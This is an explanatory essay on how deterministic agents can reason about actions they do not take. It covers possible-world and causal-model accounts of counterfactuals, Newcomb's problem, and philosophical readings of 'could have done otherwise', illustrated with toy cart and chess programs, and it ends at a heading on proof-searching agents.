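# Whether an agent discovers or constructs the consequences of actions it does not take

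## What a deterministic agent asks when it asks what would happen otherwise

A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen if something were the case, usually something that is not. Anyone who makes a decision uses counterfactuals to compare options, most of which they will not take. A deterministic program can return only one output in a given situation, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what counterfactuals about its other outputs describe. Some hold that there is a fact about what would have followed from an output the program does not return, and that a good theory of choice has to identify it. Others hold that there is no such fact, so the answer has to come from the program's own model.

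A program of a few lines is enough to raise the issue:

```
def choose():
    north = payoff_if("north")
    south = payoff_if("south")
    if north >= south:
        return "north"
    return "south"
```

Suppose the program steers a delivery cart at a fork, and `payoff_if` yields 8 for the north road and 3 for the south road. The program returns "north" every time it runs on those numbers, because 8 is larger than 3. The if-clause in "if the program had returned south, the payoff would have been 3" could consistently describe a different program, or this program with different numbers. But the programmer meant the variable `south` to concern this program, at this fork, with these numbers, and under those conditions the program never returns "south". It still needs the 3 to make the comparison, so there remains the question of what makes 3 the right number rather than 30.

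### A player inside the game

The question is easy to answer when the agent is separate from the thing it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrate this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function that takes a sequence of button presses and returns a sequence of pixels. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he can work out what every sequence of presses would produce, including the ones he will never make. Asking what would have happened if he had pressed left means asking for the function's value at left, and a function has a value at every input whether or not anyone supplies it.

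Emmy, the other character in the survey, is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she reasons about and acts on, and is made of the same stuff as the rest of it. Her choice is an event in that world, and only one choice takes place. Demski and Garrabrant list several differences between embedded agents and Alexei. Embedded agents have no clean channels for input and output, are smaller than their world and so cannot hold a full model of it, and can reason about and alter themselves. A world much larger than the agent may also contain copies of it.

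Much of the standard theory of rational agents describes Alexei. In AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal learner, the agent weighs every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. Even the simplest formula for choice, arg max, needs a function that scores each action before it can return the highest-scoring one, and Emmy has not been given such a function.

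Emmy might try to construct a counterfactual from probabilities. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is P(A and B) divided by P(A). If Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain she won't take A, then P(A and B) and P(A) are both zero, and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Using formal proof instead of probability also causes trouble, because in the five-and-ten problem an agent that reasons this way can end up taking five dollars when it could take ten.

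The function `payoff_if` is part of the agent's model of the world. In Alexei's case, the world contains a matching function, the game. In the cart's case, the world contains the south road, with its length and its potholes, but no trip down it. The dispute is over whether something in the world nonetheless makes the payoff the model assigns to that trip right or wrong.

It is easy to find out what a deterministic program would do if its observations were different. The program above, for example, returns "south" when run with payoffs of 2 and 9. It implements a policy, which is a function from everything an agent might observe to the action it would take. Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* separates the policy from the source code, which is one way of writing the policy down in a programming language. Different programs can share a policy. The difficult question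 is what would happen if the same code returned something else on the same observations, which is logically impossible because each program has only one policy.

### What "if" can mean

The simplest reading of "if", found in logic textbooks, is the material conditional. "If P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, applied this reading to a statement from an opinion survey of the day, that if the Chinese entered the Vietnam conflict, the United States would use nuclear weapons. A respondent who felt sure that China would stay out would have to tick "true" for that reason alone, which is plainly bad reasoning. The problem is worse for the cart. Since its program does not return "south", the statement "if it returns 'south', the payoff is 3" is true, and it remains true with 30 or minus a million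 in place of 3. An agent that already knew its own output could not use these conditionals to rank the roads.

Ernest Adams published the standard pair of examples in 1970:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Nearly everyone accepts the indicative conditional "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did", because somebody shot Kennedy. Nearly everyone rejects the subjunctive conditional "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have", unless they suspect that another gunman was ready. Treating both as material conditionals can't explain this difference, because if Oswald did it, both if-clauses are false and both sentences come out true. David Lewis concluded that English has two sorts of conditional. *Counterfactuals* (Arregui, 2025) recounts that Stalnaker disagreed, giving both sentences the same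 underlying meaning and attributing the difference to what the speakers take for granted.

The contrast also appears before anyone has acted. Arregui repeats an example of Dorothy Edgington's in which one of two prisoners, Smith or Jones, is sure to try to escape tonight. Jones is daring and Smith is timid. "If Jones doesn't try to escape, Smith will" seems right, given that one of them is going to. "If Jones were not to try, Smith would" seems wrong, because Jones's staying in bed would not make Smith braver. An agent about to act can take "if I go south" in either way, as information about itself or as a change it makes to the world.

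The word "counterfactual" is slightly misleading here, since a subjunctive conditional may have a true if-clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a patient who has exactly the symptoms he would have shown had he swallowed arsenic. A doctor could offer that conditional as evidence that he did swallow it. Similarly, an agent that is still deliberating does not know which of its action counterfactuals, the conditionals about what its possible actions would bring about, has the true if-clause.

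### Nearest possible worlds

Stalnaker began with Frank Ramsey's test for whether to believe a conditional, which is to add the if-clause to one's beliefs, adjust the others just enough to restore consistency, and see whether the then-clause holds. He turned this into an account of truth by replacing the adjusted beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things could be. On his account, "If A, then B" is true when B is true in the world where A holds and which otherwise differs least from the actual one. Lewis's 1973 version differs in detail, for instance in letting several worlds tie as most similar to the actual one. His book opens with "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". This is true if kangaroos topple over in the worlds that resemble ours as closely as their having no tails allows. In those worlds gravity is the same and kangaroos have the same build apart from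 the tail, so they fall over.

The answer then depends on what counts as resemblance, and Kit Fine raised a problem with this in 1975. If Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles looks far more like our peaceful world than a world in ruins does. Lewis answered in 1979 by ranking the criteria for resemblance. Avoiding large violations of the laws of nature matters most, then keeping as much of history as possible exactly the same, then avoiding small violations. Approximate likeness in particular events counts for little or nothing. The short circuit is an extra small violation that makes its world more distant, so in the closest world where Nixon presses the button, war follows.

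Sidney Morgenbesser gave a counterexample to Lewis's ranking. You decline to bet on a coin, the coin lands heads, and a friend says that if you had bet on heads you would have won. The remark seems true, but only because the friend holds the result of the toss fixed, and that result is the kind of particular fact Lewis ranked low. Lewis admitted he did not know what to make of such cases.

Under this ranking, the nearest world where the cart goes south shares our history until shortly before the fork, when a tiny violation of law makes the steering malfunction and turns the wheels. The payoff there is plausibly 3, so the nearest-world account gives a usable answer about the cart's movement. It gives no useful answer about the program's output, because there is no possible world where `choose`, correctly executed on 8 and 3, returns "south". On both Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts, a conditional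 with an impossible if-clause is automatically true, so it would be true whatever payoff it named.

Stalnaker held that all the non-conditional facts together might leave the truth of a counterfactual open. He set formal conditions on selecting the nearest world, such as that the actual world must be selected if the if-clause is already true, but he expected many ways of selecting to meet them all. In W. V. Quine's example, Caesar is in command during the Korean War. He would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his ruthlessness, but catapults if it is about the weapons he knew. Stalnaker still thought that people can have evidence about situations that never arise, and that the truth of a conditional should not in general depend on anyone's attitude to its parts. His paper therefore leaves room for both sides of the later dispute, since it allows that the facts may not settle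 which selection to use but does not treat the choice as a matter of taste.

### Surgery on a causal model

Judea Pearl's account starts from mechanisms instead of resemblance. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl 2013) represents a situation by a set of variables. The values of background variables come from outside the model, and every other variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. To evaluate "if X had been x", one replaces the equation for X with X = x and solves the resulting set of equations. This replacement is called an intervention, and the counterfactual value of any other variable is its value in the altered model.

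A toy version of the Kennedy case needs three variables: whether Oswald fires, whether someone else fires, and whether Kennedy dies. The equation for the third is "Kennedy dies if either of them fires". For the indicative sentence, we keep Kennedy's death as known and add that Oswald did not fire, so someone else did. The subjunctive sentence takes three steps. First, we use the evidence to fill in the background, so that Oswald fired and nobody else did. Second, we intervene by setting Oswald to "does not fire". Third, we solve the equations again and find that nobody fires and Kennedy lives. According to Pearl, the difference is that the death stays true throughout the indicative calculation but is left open in the subjunctive one.

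We can add one equation to the toy model so that an accomplice fires exactly when Oswald does not. In the actual events, Oswald still fires, the accomplice does not, and Kennedy dies. But the same surgery that stops Oswald from firing now makes the accomplice fire, so Kennedy still dies. The two models contain the same actual events but give different counterfactual results. An intervention therefore has a result only relative to a model, which Pearl presents as representing an agent's beliefs about how things depend on one another.

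This does not mean that any model will do. Pearl's equations are meant to describe physical mechanisms, and experiments can check some of their consequences. If doctors assign a treatment at random, they can estimate its average effect. They cannot measure the fraction of recovered patients who would have stayed ill without the treatment, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it. A single agent's action counterfactuals in a single situation are closer to that fraction than to the average effect. Past experience with south roads is relevant to this trip, but only under a model that treats the trips as alike.

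An embedded agent must also choose which equation to cut. If it cuts the equation for the cart's wheels, the cart goes south while the program's output remains "north". If it cuts the equation for the program's output instead, whatever depends on that output changes too, perhaps including a second cart that runs the same code. Demski and Garrabrant raise this question with two robots that have identical code and experiences. They write that whether one robot's decision controls both depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

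### Newcomb's problem

The choice of counterfactual matters in practice because most theories of rational choice have a slot for one. The expected utility of an act is an average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each is if one performs the act. For an act A and possible states of the world S1, S2 and so on:

EU(A) = P(S1 if A) × U(A and S1) + P(S2 if A) × U(A and S2) + …

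The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the formula through a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He overlooks the formula's "if A", because his chance of passing may depend on whether he studies. Suppose passing adds 10 units of utility, studying subtracts 2, and studying raises his chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.8. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, and not studying has 0.3 × 10 = 3.

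"The probability of S if A" has two leading readings. In evidential decision theory (EDT) it is the conditional probability of S given A, so the agent chooses the act that would be the best news. In causal decision theory (CDT) the agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Stalnaker proposed one way to do this, using the probability of the counterfactual "if I did A, S would obtain". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978. Pearl's formula for rational action, which uses interventions instead of nearest worlds, is another version of CDT. The choice of reading makes no difference for the student.

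What an agent means by "what would happen otherwise" makes a large difference in a case that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has set out two boxes, and you may take both or only the second. The first holds a thousand dollars. The second holds a million dollars if the being predicted that you would take only the second box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The being has already made its prediction and filled the boxes.

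| | Million in the second box | Second box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | 1,000,000 dollars | 0 dollars |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |

Suppose that the being is right 99 percent of the time whichever way people choose, and that utility is proportional to money. An agent who follows EDT expects 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars from taking one box and 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars from taking both. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff for any predictor with an accuracy above 0.5005.

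An agent who follows CDT instead treats the probability q that the million is already in the box as fixed, since nothing the agent does now can alter it. Taking one box is worth q × 1,000,000 dollars, and taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more, whatever q is. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online reference work, describes the agent as imagining the world exactly as it is up to the moment of the physical act, changing only the act, and letting time run forward under the usual laws. An agent who expects to take both boxes, and so believes the second box is empty, therefore imagines taking only that box and getting nothing.

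Neither answer has won general agreement. Martin Gardner discussed the puzzle in *Scientific American* in 1973, and Nozick went through the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve it. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* reports that 89 favored taking one box and 37 favored taking both. Five proposed some form of cheating, and the rest thought the conditions impossible or the predictor self-contradictory. Those who take one box can point out that they end up richer. Defenders of CDT reply that the setup rewards irrational people, and that this is no reason to be irrational.

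Nozick's worry about the one-box reasoning came from a parallel case. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One died young of an inherited disease, and anyone who inherits the gene for it also inherits a tendency toward scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer academic life to professional baseball, but he might choose baseball because choosing scholarship would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick called that reasoning "perfectly wild", since the son's career cannot change who his father was. He also warned that a clear case does not by itself decide an unclear one.

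Suppose the agent is a program, and the being predicts its choice by running a copy of its code on exactly the same observations. The son's decision had no effect on who his father was, but here the same computation determines both what goes in the box and what the agent does. To compare its options as CDT requires, the agent must imagine, for one of them, that the copy returns one answer while the original does the other, which can't happen if the program runs correctly. EDT avoids this as long as the agent is uncertain of its choice, but once the agent has worked out its own output, the probabilities conditional on the other option are again 0/0.

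Researchers disagree about what a deterministic agent needs in order to reason about actions it will not take. Demski and Garrabrant list as an open problem how to reason about what would happen if one took action B, given a proof that one will take action A. Researchers have mostly worked on that problem as though a correct counterfactual exists, even when the if-clause is impossible, and as though a well-designed agent would need it. A rival view is that there is no correct counterfactual to find, because the world contains only the action taken and its results, and the alternatives exist only in the agent's model of the world. On this view, the remaining question is why one way of modeling the alternatives should be better than another.

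An agent may also be able to choose without any counterfactuals. Taylor describes an agent that has not yet worked out what it will do, so several actions are still possible as far as it knows. It uses material conditionals to deduce what follows from each and takes the action with the best guaranteed result. With more time to compute, it could rule out all but one of those actions, and every conditional about the others would become trivially true, but it acts before then.

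## What "could have done otherwise" means for a deterministic program, 1969 to the present

An agent that has not finished computing can treat several actions as possible, although it will take only one. People do this too, and afterwards they say that they could have done otherwise. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this can be true in a deterministic world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* describes determinism as the claim that the laws of nature are not probabilistic and cover everything. Incompatibilists think that nobody in such a world has free will. Compatibilists disagree, and many of them defend a reading of "could have done otherwise" that can be true there. Computer scientists have wanted such a reading because a program that chooses has to compare its options, and nobody doubts that the program is deterministic.

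A chess program is playing White. It can give checkmate this turn with its queen, or it can move its rook off the back rank, in which case Black gives checkmate next. The program lists the legal moves, scores each by looking ahead, and plays the one with the highest score, so in this position it always plays the queen move. The rules of chess also allow the rook move, and sometimes that is all people mean when they say that a player could have made a move. But a delivery cart at a fork in the road has no rule book, so a general account of "could have done otherwise" has to rest on something else.

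### If it had chosen to

G. E. Moore suggested in his 1912 book *Ethics* that "I could have done otherwise" often means "I would have done otherwise if I had chosen to". Philosophers call this the conditional analysis of "could". For the chess program, choosing a move amounts to giving it the highest score. If the rook move had scored highest, the program would have played it, so in this sense the program could have played it. If the program's link to the board had failed, the program would not have played the rook move even if it had scored highest, so it could not have played it.

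This conditional can be true even if the program is deterministic, because the if-clause describes a case in which something earlier was different. (Philosophers still dispute whether the past or the laws would have had to differ.) The conditional is also easy to check, since we can give the rook move a higher number and run the program. But, as with the cart, we learn only about a program with different numbers in it.

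### Disconnecting the output

John McCarthy wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving that some strategy achieves its goal. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wrote that such a program must be able to show that it has alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine", and they gave "can" an exact definition for this purpose.

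McCarthy and Hayes's "Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence" (1969) represents the world as a system of finite automata, machines that each have a limited number of states and send one another signals along fixed lines. A machine's state and the signals it receives determine its next state, and its state determines the signals it sends. To find out what one machine can do, we disconnect its output lines and put whatever signals we like on them. The machine can bring about a condition if some sequence of those signals would eventually put the system in a state that meets it. This definition does not depend on what causes the signals the machine actually sends.

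Their example has three machines, all starting in state 0. Machine 1 sends the number 2 at the first step and 1 at every later step. Machine 2 keeps a running total of what it receives. Machine 3 also has a line to machine 2, and its signals count double, but it always sends 0. Machine 2 therefore jumps from 0 to 2 and keeps rising, so it is never in state 1. If we disconnect machine 1 and send a 1 in place of its opening 2, machine 2 goes to state 1, which means that machine 1 can put it there. Machine 3 cannot, because machine 1's opening 2 takes the total past 1 whatever machine 3 adds. McCarthy (2000) returned to this example in a paper that opens with a remark by four-year-old Sarah McCarthy, "I can, but I won't," which also describes machine 1.

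We can treat the chess program the same way by disconnecting it from the board and entering the rook move by hand. The rook moves and Black gives checkmate, so the program can lose. If the opponent's moves come from outside the system, the definition can take two forms. We can require one fixed sequence of outputs that works whatever the opponent does, or we can let the outputs depend on the opponent's moves. The difference matters in chess because a forced win often needs different moves against different defenses.

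McCarthy and Hayes handle counterfactuals with the same method. For "If I had struck this match yesterday, it would have lit", we imagine cutting the nerves where they leave the speaker's head and sending the signals for striking the match through them. Whether the match would have lit is then a definite question about the altered system, and the answer depends on facts such as whether the match was wet. They thought a program would need sentences like this to learn from its mistakes.

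On this definition, what an agent can do depends on its place in the system and not on what is inside it. McCarthy and Hayes admit that this is counterintuitive, and they make it less so by moving the point where they disconnect the agent from the rest of the system. If we disconnect a man at the joints, he can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would carry him over it. If we disconnect him where nerve signals reach the muscles, he can no longer make the jump, because his muscles are too weak, but he can still ride a unicycle, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright. If we disconnect him at an imaginary "organ of will" that passes decisions to the rest of the brain, he cannot dial the President's secret telephone number, because he does not know it. Narrowing the definition further would eventually produce a useless sense of "can", in which people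 can do only what they actually do. McCarthy and Hayes therefore recommend against looking for a single best notion of "can".

The answers also depend on how one divides the world into machines. McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching a room full of people. One treats each person as a machine. The other treats all the heads as one machine and all the bodies as another, and so may reach different conclusions about what would have happened if some machine had acted differently. McCarthy and Hayes side with the first Martian because a head interacts more closely with its own body than with other heads, even after people leave the room. They also argue that although an automaton can be split into two parts in an enormous number of ways, few automata have even one split in which the parts exchange only a few different signals. An automaton with one such split is therefore very unlikely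 to have a second. They conclude that our usual division into people and things almost certainly has an objective, preferred status, and that the counterfactuals based on it do too.

McCarthy and Hayes do not do the counting. A completed count might justify treating people as units, but it would not determine whether to disconnect them at the joints or at the nerves. Their definition also has a problem with copies, as does surgery on a causal model. Disconnecting one copy of a program leaves the others unchanged, so a program that used this definition in Newcomb's problem would take both boxes.

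McCarthy's short note *Concepts Defined Relative to a Theory* (1980) proposes that counterfactuals are hard to explain because we can define them only in terms of a theory about the world, not in terms of the world itself. He thought they could still be quite useful. His later draft *A Cartesian Product Theory of Counterfactuals* (1983) describes the kind of theory he had in mind, which represents the state of the world as a list of separate components so that we can give one component a different value.

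### Playing the game again

Another approach is to look at what the agent does in similar conditions. J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher who criticized Moore's analysis, wrote in a footnote that he had missed a very short putt and was convinced he could have holed it. He did not mean that he would have holed it if he had tried, because he did try. He said he was talking about conditions "as they precisely were", but added that further experiments might confirm his belief.

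In *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, a revision of a 2002 paper, Taylor and Dennett (2010) read "Austin could have holed the putt" as saying that he holes it in at least one world from some set of possible worlds. Logic alone does not determine which worlds belong in the set. If the laws are deterministic and the set contains only exact duplicates of our world up to the moment of the putt, Austin misses in all of them. If the set includes worlds where he has had years of lessons, then even a hopeless golfer could have holed it. Taylor and Dennett recommend a narrow range of worlds much like ours, but see no good reason to narrow it to exact duplicates. If Austin tested the claim with more putts, his stance or the breeze would differ slightly each time, so the tests would be pointless if only exact duplicates counted.

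Taylor and Dennett make the same argument with chess programs. A computer's "random" numbers normally come from a formula, so programs that use them can play a varied series of games but will play the same series again after a cold restart. To learn what a program is able to do, we have to vary the conditions a little and watch how it plays, because an exact repeat gives no new information.

The program with the queen and the rook still gives checkmate with the queen if we change the random digits, speed up the clock or put an irrelevant pawn on another square. On Taylor and Dennett's reading, then, it could not have played the rook move, unless we include worlds where it scores positions very differently. If two queen moves give checkmate and a random digit breaks the tie, the program could have played the one it didn't choose, because in some very similar games it does. Likewise, a program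 that runs out of time just before it finds a strong move could have found it.

This fits how people talk about skill, though the boundary of the set is vague, and Taylor and Dennett accept that vagueness as part of counterfactual thinking. It does not provide a case where the same program gets the same inputs, runs correctly and returns a different output.

Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, a critical commentary, objects that a chess computer connected to a source of quantum randomness would not repeat its games from a cold start. Such a computer could indeed make different moves from exactly the same starting state, but Taylor and Dennett doubt that this would give it any opportunity or competence worth having. Genuinely random digits would not improve its chess, and ordinary users couldn't tell them from the output of a formula. The commentary proposes that randomness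 help generate options and that a nearly deterministic process select among them.

### Options inside the program

The accounts so far say little about how a deterministic program comes to have options to compare. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, splits the process into two parts. One part works out the possible actions and their consequences, and the other picks the action whose consequences the agent prefers. He writes this in situation calculus, a logical language in which Result(a, s) stands for the situation that follows when action a occurs in situation s. For two actions, the rule of choice is:

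```
Choose(a1, a2, s) = a1  if the agent prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s)
                    a2  otherwise
```

The theory of Result is non-deterministic because it gives the outcome of each action without specifying which action occurs. Adding the statement that the agent does whatever Choose selects makes the whole theory deterministic. McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who always prefers more money and would have two million dollars after action A1 or one million after action A2. It follows that John does A1, and the proof uses the outcome of A2 even though A2 never happens.

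McCarthy adds that Result(a, s), as the agent computes it, belongs to a space of approximate situations that the agent uses to make decisions, and is not a full state of the world. He thought that working out what kind of thing Result(a, s) should be was part of the problem of building human-level AI. The chess program uses board positions. It stores the position after the rook move and gives it a low score, and nothing in the world has to correspond to that position.

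A program can also play well without having options in this sense. Ken Thompson built programs for endgames with five or fewer pieces that look up each move in a table. A table for tic-tac-toe could reproduce every move of a program that looks ahead, but the table program would not compare any actions, so McCarthy denied it free will. His criterion depends on a system's internal structure as well as its behavior, though he thought behavior could be evidence. He proposed an experiment in which a prize bounces off six baffles, each of which can deflect it either way, and an ape uses a lever to choose which side the prize starts from. The baffles can be arranged in 64 ways. If an ape trained on 32 of them could handle the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy would conclude that it was predicting the bounces.

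The computer scientist Gary Drescher reached a similar view. His book *Good and Real* (2006) addresses the worry that human choices are an illusion if everything we do is determined. In his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he calls people "choice machines" and argues that choices can exist in a universe with no exceptions to determinism. McCarthy thought that Drescher's "choice system" corresponded pretty well to his own theory. Both contrast a choice system with one that has a fixed response for each situation and does not predict what its actions would lead to.

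In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses a similar mechanism to explain why people feel that they could do several things. He starts with a simple planner, a program that is given a starting state, a goal and a set of actions that turn one state into another, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. One method is forward chaining, in which the planner labels each state "reachable" when it finds a path there from the start, and continues until it has labeled the goal. If it starts in San Jose and can get to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, it labels both cities reachable.

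The planner's own actions must carry the label from the start, or it would have nothing to search. In the chess example, the program marks the queen move and the rook move as available before it knows the value of either. It finds that the queen move leads to a win and the rook move leads to a position where Black can give checkmate, and it marks both resulting positions as reachable. It then compares them and returns the queen move. Yudkowsky treats "I could do X" as a report that the speaker has found a chain of actions leading to X. It is short for "I could reach X by doing Y, if I wanted."

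Yudkowsky argues that the possibilities seem to people to be out in the world, rather than labels. When people hear that the world is deterministic, they take this to mean that every action except one is impossible, which clashes with the labels. He distinguishes this "could" from one that only expresses some probability, as in "I could have a heart attack at any time," which does not mean that I could have one any time I wanted.

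He argues that possibility belongs to the agent's map, its model of the world. He asks what arrangement of particles would make it true that there are three apples on a table and could be four. It is hard to say how that arrangement would differ from one with three apples where there could not be four. The argument is persuasive for the apples and table alone, but less so when a robot arm is present. Whether the arm can add a fourth apple depends on its motors and reach, and McCarthy and Hayes's definition gives a definite answer based on those facts.

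Yudkowsky also claims that a decision algorithm cannot work by directly outputting the only action it can output. Thompson's endgame programs are close to counterexamples, since during play they just read out a stored move. But someone first had to work out which moves to store. A program that has to find the best move itself still needs to suppose that it makes moves it will not make. It is harder to say how it should reason under those suppositions, especially if it chooses by searching for proofs.

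### Alternatives at the level of agents

Almost 60 percent of philosophers in a 2020 survey called themselves compatibilists, but some of them think that free will does not require alternatives. The philosopher Christian List keeps the requirement and tries to show that deterministic systems can meet it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) sets three conditions for free will. A system must be an agent that acts on something like beliefs and desires, it must have alternative possibilities to choose from, and those beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does.

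In List's account, whether a system has alternatives depends on the level at which we describe it. Suppose we describe a chess program only as trying to win and rating two moves as equally good. A vast number of memory states fit that description, and some lead to one move while others lead to the other. Both moves are therefore possible given this description, even though the exact memory state allows only one. A system can thus be deterministic at the level of its circuits and indeterministic at the level at which we describe it as an agent. List holds that the agent level is what matters for free will.

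McCarthy had noticed the same structure in a 1980 note, which describes an automaton with an astronomical number of states and points out that if we track only a few features of the state, the resulting coarse automaton will usually be highly indeterminate. In 2000 he gave a chess version. Superhuman Martians could predict a program's move by following the electronics, and someone with less computing power could run the program on another computer. A human player might only be able to rule out the obviously disastrous moves and be unsure which of two others the program would choose. McCarthy called the player's model a nondeterministic approximation to the program. List gives the coarse description a higher standing, arguing that if we explain a system best by treating it as an agent with options, this is evidence that it really has them, just as the success of physics is evidence that gravity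 is real. He allows that followers of Dennett may prefer to say that having options is nothing more than the usefulness of the explanation.

He then applies the test to AI. If someone asks why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping, a good answer will treat stopping as something the car could have done. When we explain an action by an agent's goals, we assume that the agent had several options, evaluated them and picked one. So any AI system that we explain best in this way has alternatives. List thinks that some current systems may qualify, and cites evidence that language models form internal representations of space and time. But he says that a chess computer does not have free will, because we can describe it equally well as a function that takes each board position to the next one, without mentioning choice. In a footnote he concedes that we may need the program's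 goal to say which function it is.

List's argument also has a gap between its two halves. A coarse description leaves the program an alternative move only if some memory state that fits the description leads to that move. If the description includes the program's goal of winning and the fact that it has found a checkmate with the queen, there may be no fitting state in which it moves the rook. List replies to a similar worry that predictable choices are still choices. He always orders a non-alcoholic drink, and his friends can predict it, but he does not think he lacks the capacity to order something else. The coarse description alone may leave only one option, so to defend that capacity he has to rely on the claim that explanations in terms of goals presuppose options.

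### In the model or in the world

Our chess program could have done otherwise under some of these readings but not others. The readings divide differently for a program that makes the same moves by looking them up in a table.

| Reading | Could the look-ahead program have moved the rook? | Could the table program? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional analysis | Yes | Only if editing the table counts as choosing | Whether the move depends on the choice |
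| McCarthy and Hayes | Yes | Yes | What the board does when it receives the move |
| Taylor and Dennett | No | No | What the program does in similar games |
| McCarthy (2002) and Yudkowsky | Yes | No | Whether the program compares the move with others |
| List | No | No | Whether we explain the program best as an agent with options |

McCarthy's 2002 theory and Yudkowsky's account place the alternatives in the agent's model. McCarthy and Hayes, Taylor and Dennett, and the conditional analysis treat "could" as describing an objective ability, which an agent can have without representing it. List's alternatives are also objective if we accept his realism about the agent level. McCarthy saw room for both approaches, and in 2000 he distinguished the set of results an agent can achieve from the agent's knowledge of that set.

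An agent's planner can label an outcome "reachable" when no sequence of the agent's actions would produce it. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke imagined a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in with someone he is glad to see. When he wakes, he stays willingly and believes that he could leave. If he were a program, his planner would have labelled the corridor "reachable", but the label would be wrong because his model omits the lock. McCarthy and Hayes would detect the error by disconnecting his outputs, trying every sequence of movements in their place and finding that the door stays shut.

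McCarthy and Hayes's method also gives the chess program a standard for its scores. The position it stores for the rook move should match the position that would result if someone sent that move to the board. The other objective readings help less here because they concern whether an agent could have acted differently, not what would have followed. But McCarthy and Hayes's standard depends on where one disconnects the program.

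### An agent that could not have wanted to

The best-known objection to the conditional analysis concerns agents who could not have chosen differently. In 1964 Roderick Chisholm argued that a man who would have done otherwise if he had chosen to still could not have done otherwise unless he could have chosen to. Keith Lehrer gave an example in 1968. Someone offers him a bowl of small red sugar balls, but he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. His arm works, so he would have taken one if he had chosen to. But he is unable to choose to, so it seems that he could not have taken one. Moore had considered saying that a person could have chosen differently if he would have done so had he chosen to make that choice, but this raises the same problem about the earlier choice.

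The chess program resembles Lehrer's case because, given how it scores positions, it cannot rank the rook move above checkmate. McCarthy and Hayes can respond by saying where they make the break. Lehrer can take the sweet if they disconnect him at the arm, but not if they make the break further in and hold his aversion fixed. But a break that far in may also hold his ordinary preferences fixed, in which case a man who merely dislikes sugar would be just as unable to take the sweet.

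We can use Taylor and Dennett's similar worlds to tell the two men apart. Suppose that in some of those worlds, anyone who eats a sweet gets a hundred dollars. The man who dislikes sugar eats one there, but Lehrer still doesn't. The chess program would do badly on a test like this, since its only goal is winning. We could get it to move the rook by making it play to lose, but then we would have to decide whether a world with that change is still similar.

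Yudkowsky accepts the objection's premise but denies that it refutes him. Suppose a man who is not suicidal stands at the edge of a cliff. Yudkowsky thinks it is true both that the man could jump if he chose to and that it is physically impossible that he will, because his brain will never choose it. The first claim is about which actions the man's planning treats as available, and the second is about what physics allows. This works for the cliff, but Lehrer's case is harder, because people would deny that Lehrer could take the sweet in any sense that matters. McCarthy's 2002 paper suggests an answer. Agents often discard actions with obviously bad consequences before they compare the rest, which is why people say things like "I could do that, but I really can't." If Lehrer's aversion rules out taking the sweet before he compares any actions, then taking it was never one of his options.

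List discusses Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. Dennett had used Luther to argue that a choice can be free without alternatives. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. By contrast, List says that someone who acts out of compulsion fails at least one of his three conditions. This classifies Luther and Lehrer differently, as most people would, but it relies on a prior judgment about which motives are compulsions.

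Much of this dispute is about blame, which McCarthy deliberately left out of his theory. A program that is still deliberating only has to score the rook move, not establish that it could have wanted to make it. But the objection does reveal an ambiguity in what the program supposes when it scores the move. It might suppose that its scoring puts the rook move first, as in the conditional analysis, or that its scoring is unchanged and the rook move appears on its output line, as in McCarthy and Hayes's definition. Both suppositions lead to the same board position against an ordinary opponent, but they can lead to different positions against one that has read the code and prepared a reply. If the scoring had been different, that opponent would have read different code and prepared something else, whereas changing only the output leaves its preparation as it was.

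## Agents that choose by searching for proofs, and the five-and-ten problem, 2010 to 2018

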